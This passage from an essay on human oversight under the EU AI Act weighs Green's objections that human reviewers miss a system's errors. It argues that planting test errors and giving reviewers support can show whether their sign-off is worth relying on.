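The experiments with planted errors support his first objection, but they also suggest a reply. Reviewers in the coding experiment did better after learning how their first programs had performed, so people's ability to oversee a system may depend partly on how an organisation sets up the task. A rule requiring conditions that help people oversee the system well could therefore achieve more than one requiring only that a person be involved.

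A defender of the AI Act can add that developers of high-risk systems also have duties concerning accuracy, data quality, risk management and record-keeping, so the law doesn't rely on Article 14's human overseer alone to correct a bad system's errors. Some reasons for having a person sign also don't depend on how often that person catches errors. A welfare recipient who loses a payment needs someone who can hear an objection and reverse the decision, even if that person would not have found the error unprompted.

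This reply works better against Green's first objection than his second. Requiring competence, authority and support doesn't oblige an agency to give up a system when its overseers turn out to miss most errors. Green's demand for evidence before adoption would, and it is compatible with a sign-off. The company in the customer example could plant errors in a dozen past reports and see whether the director and the billing manager find them. A dozen is too few to measure precisely how often they catch errors, but if they found only one or two, the company would know before the first discount went out that it couldn't rely on them to catch mistakes before signing.
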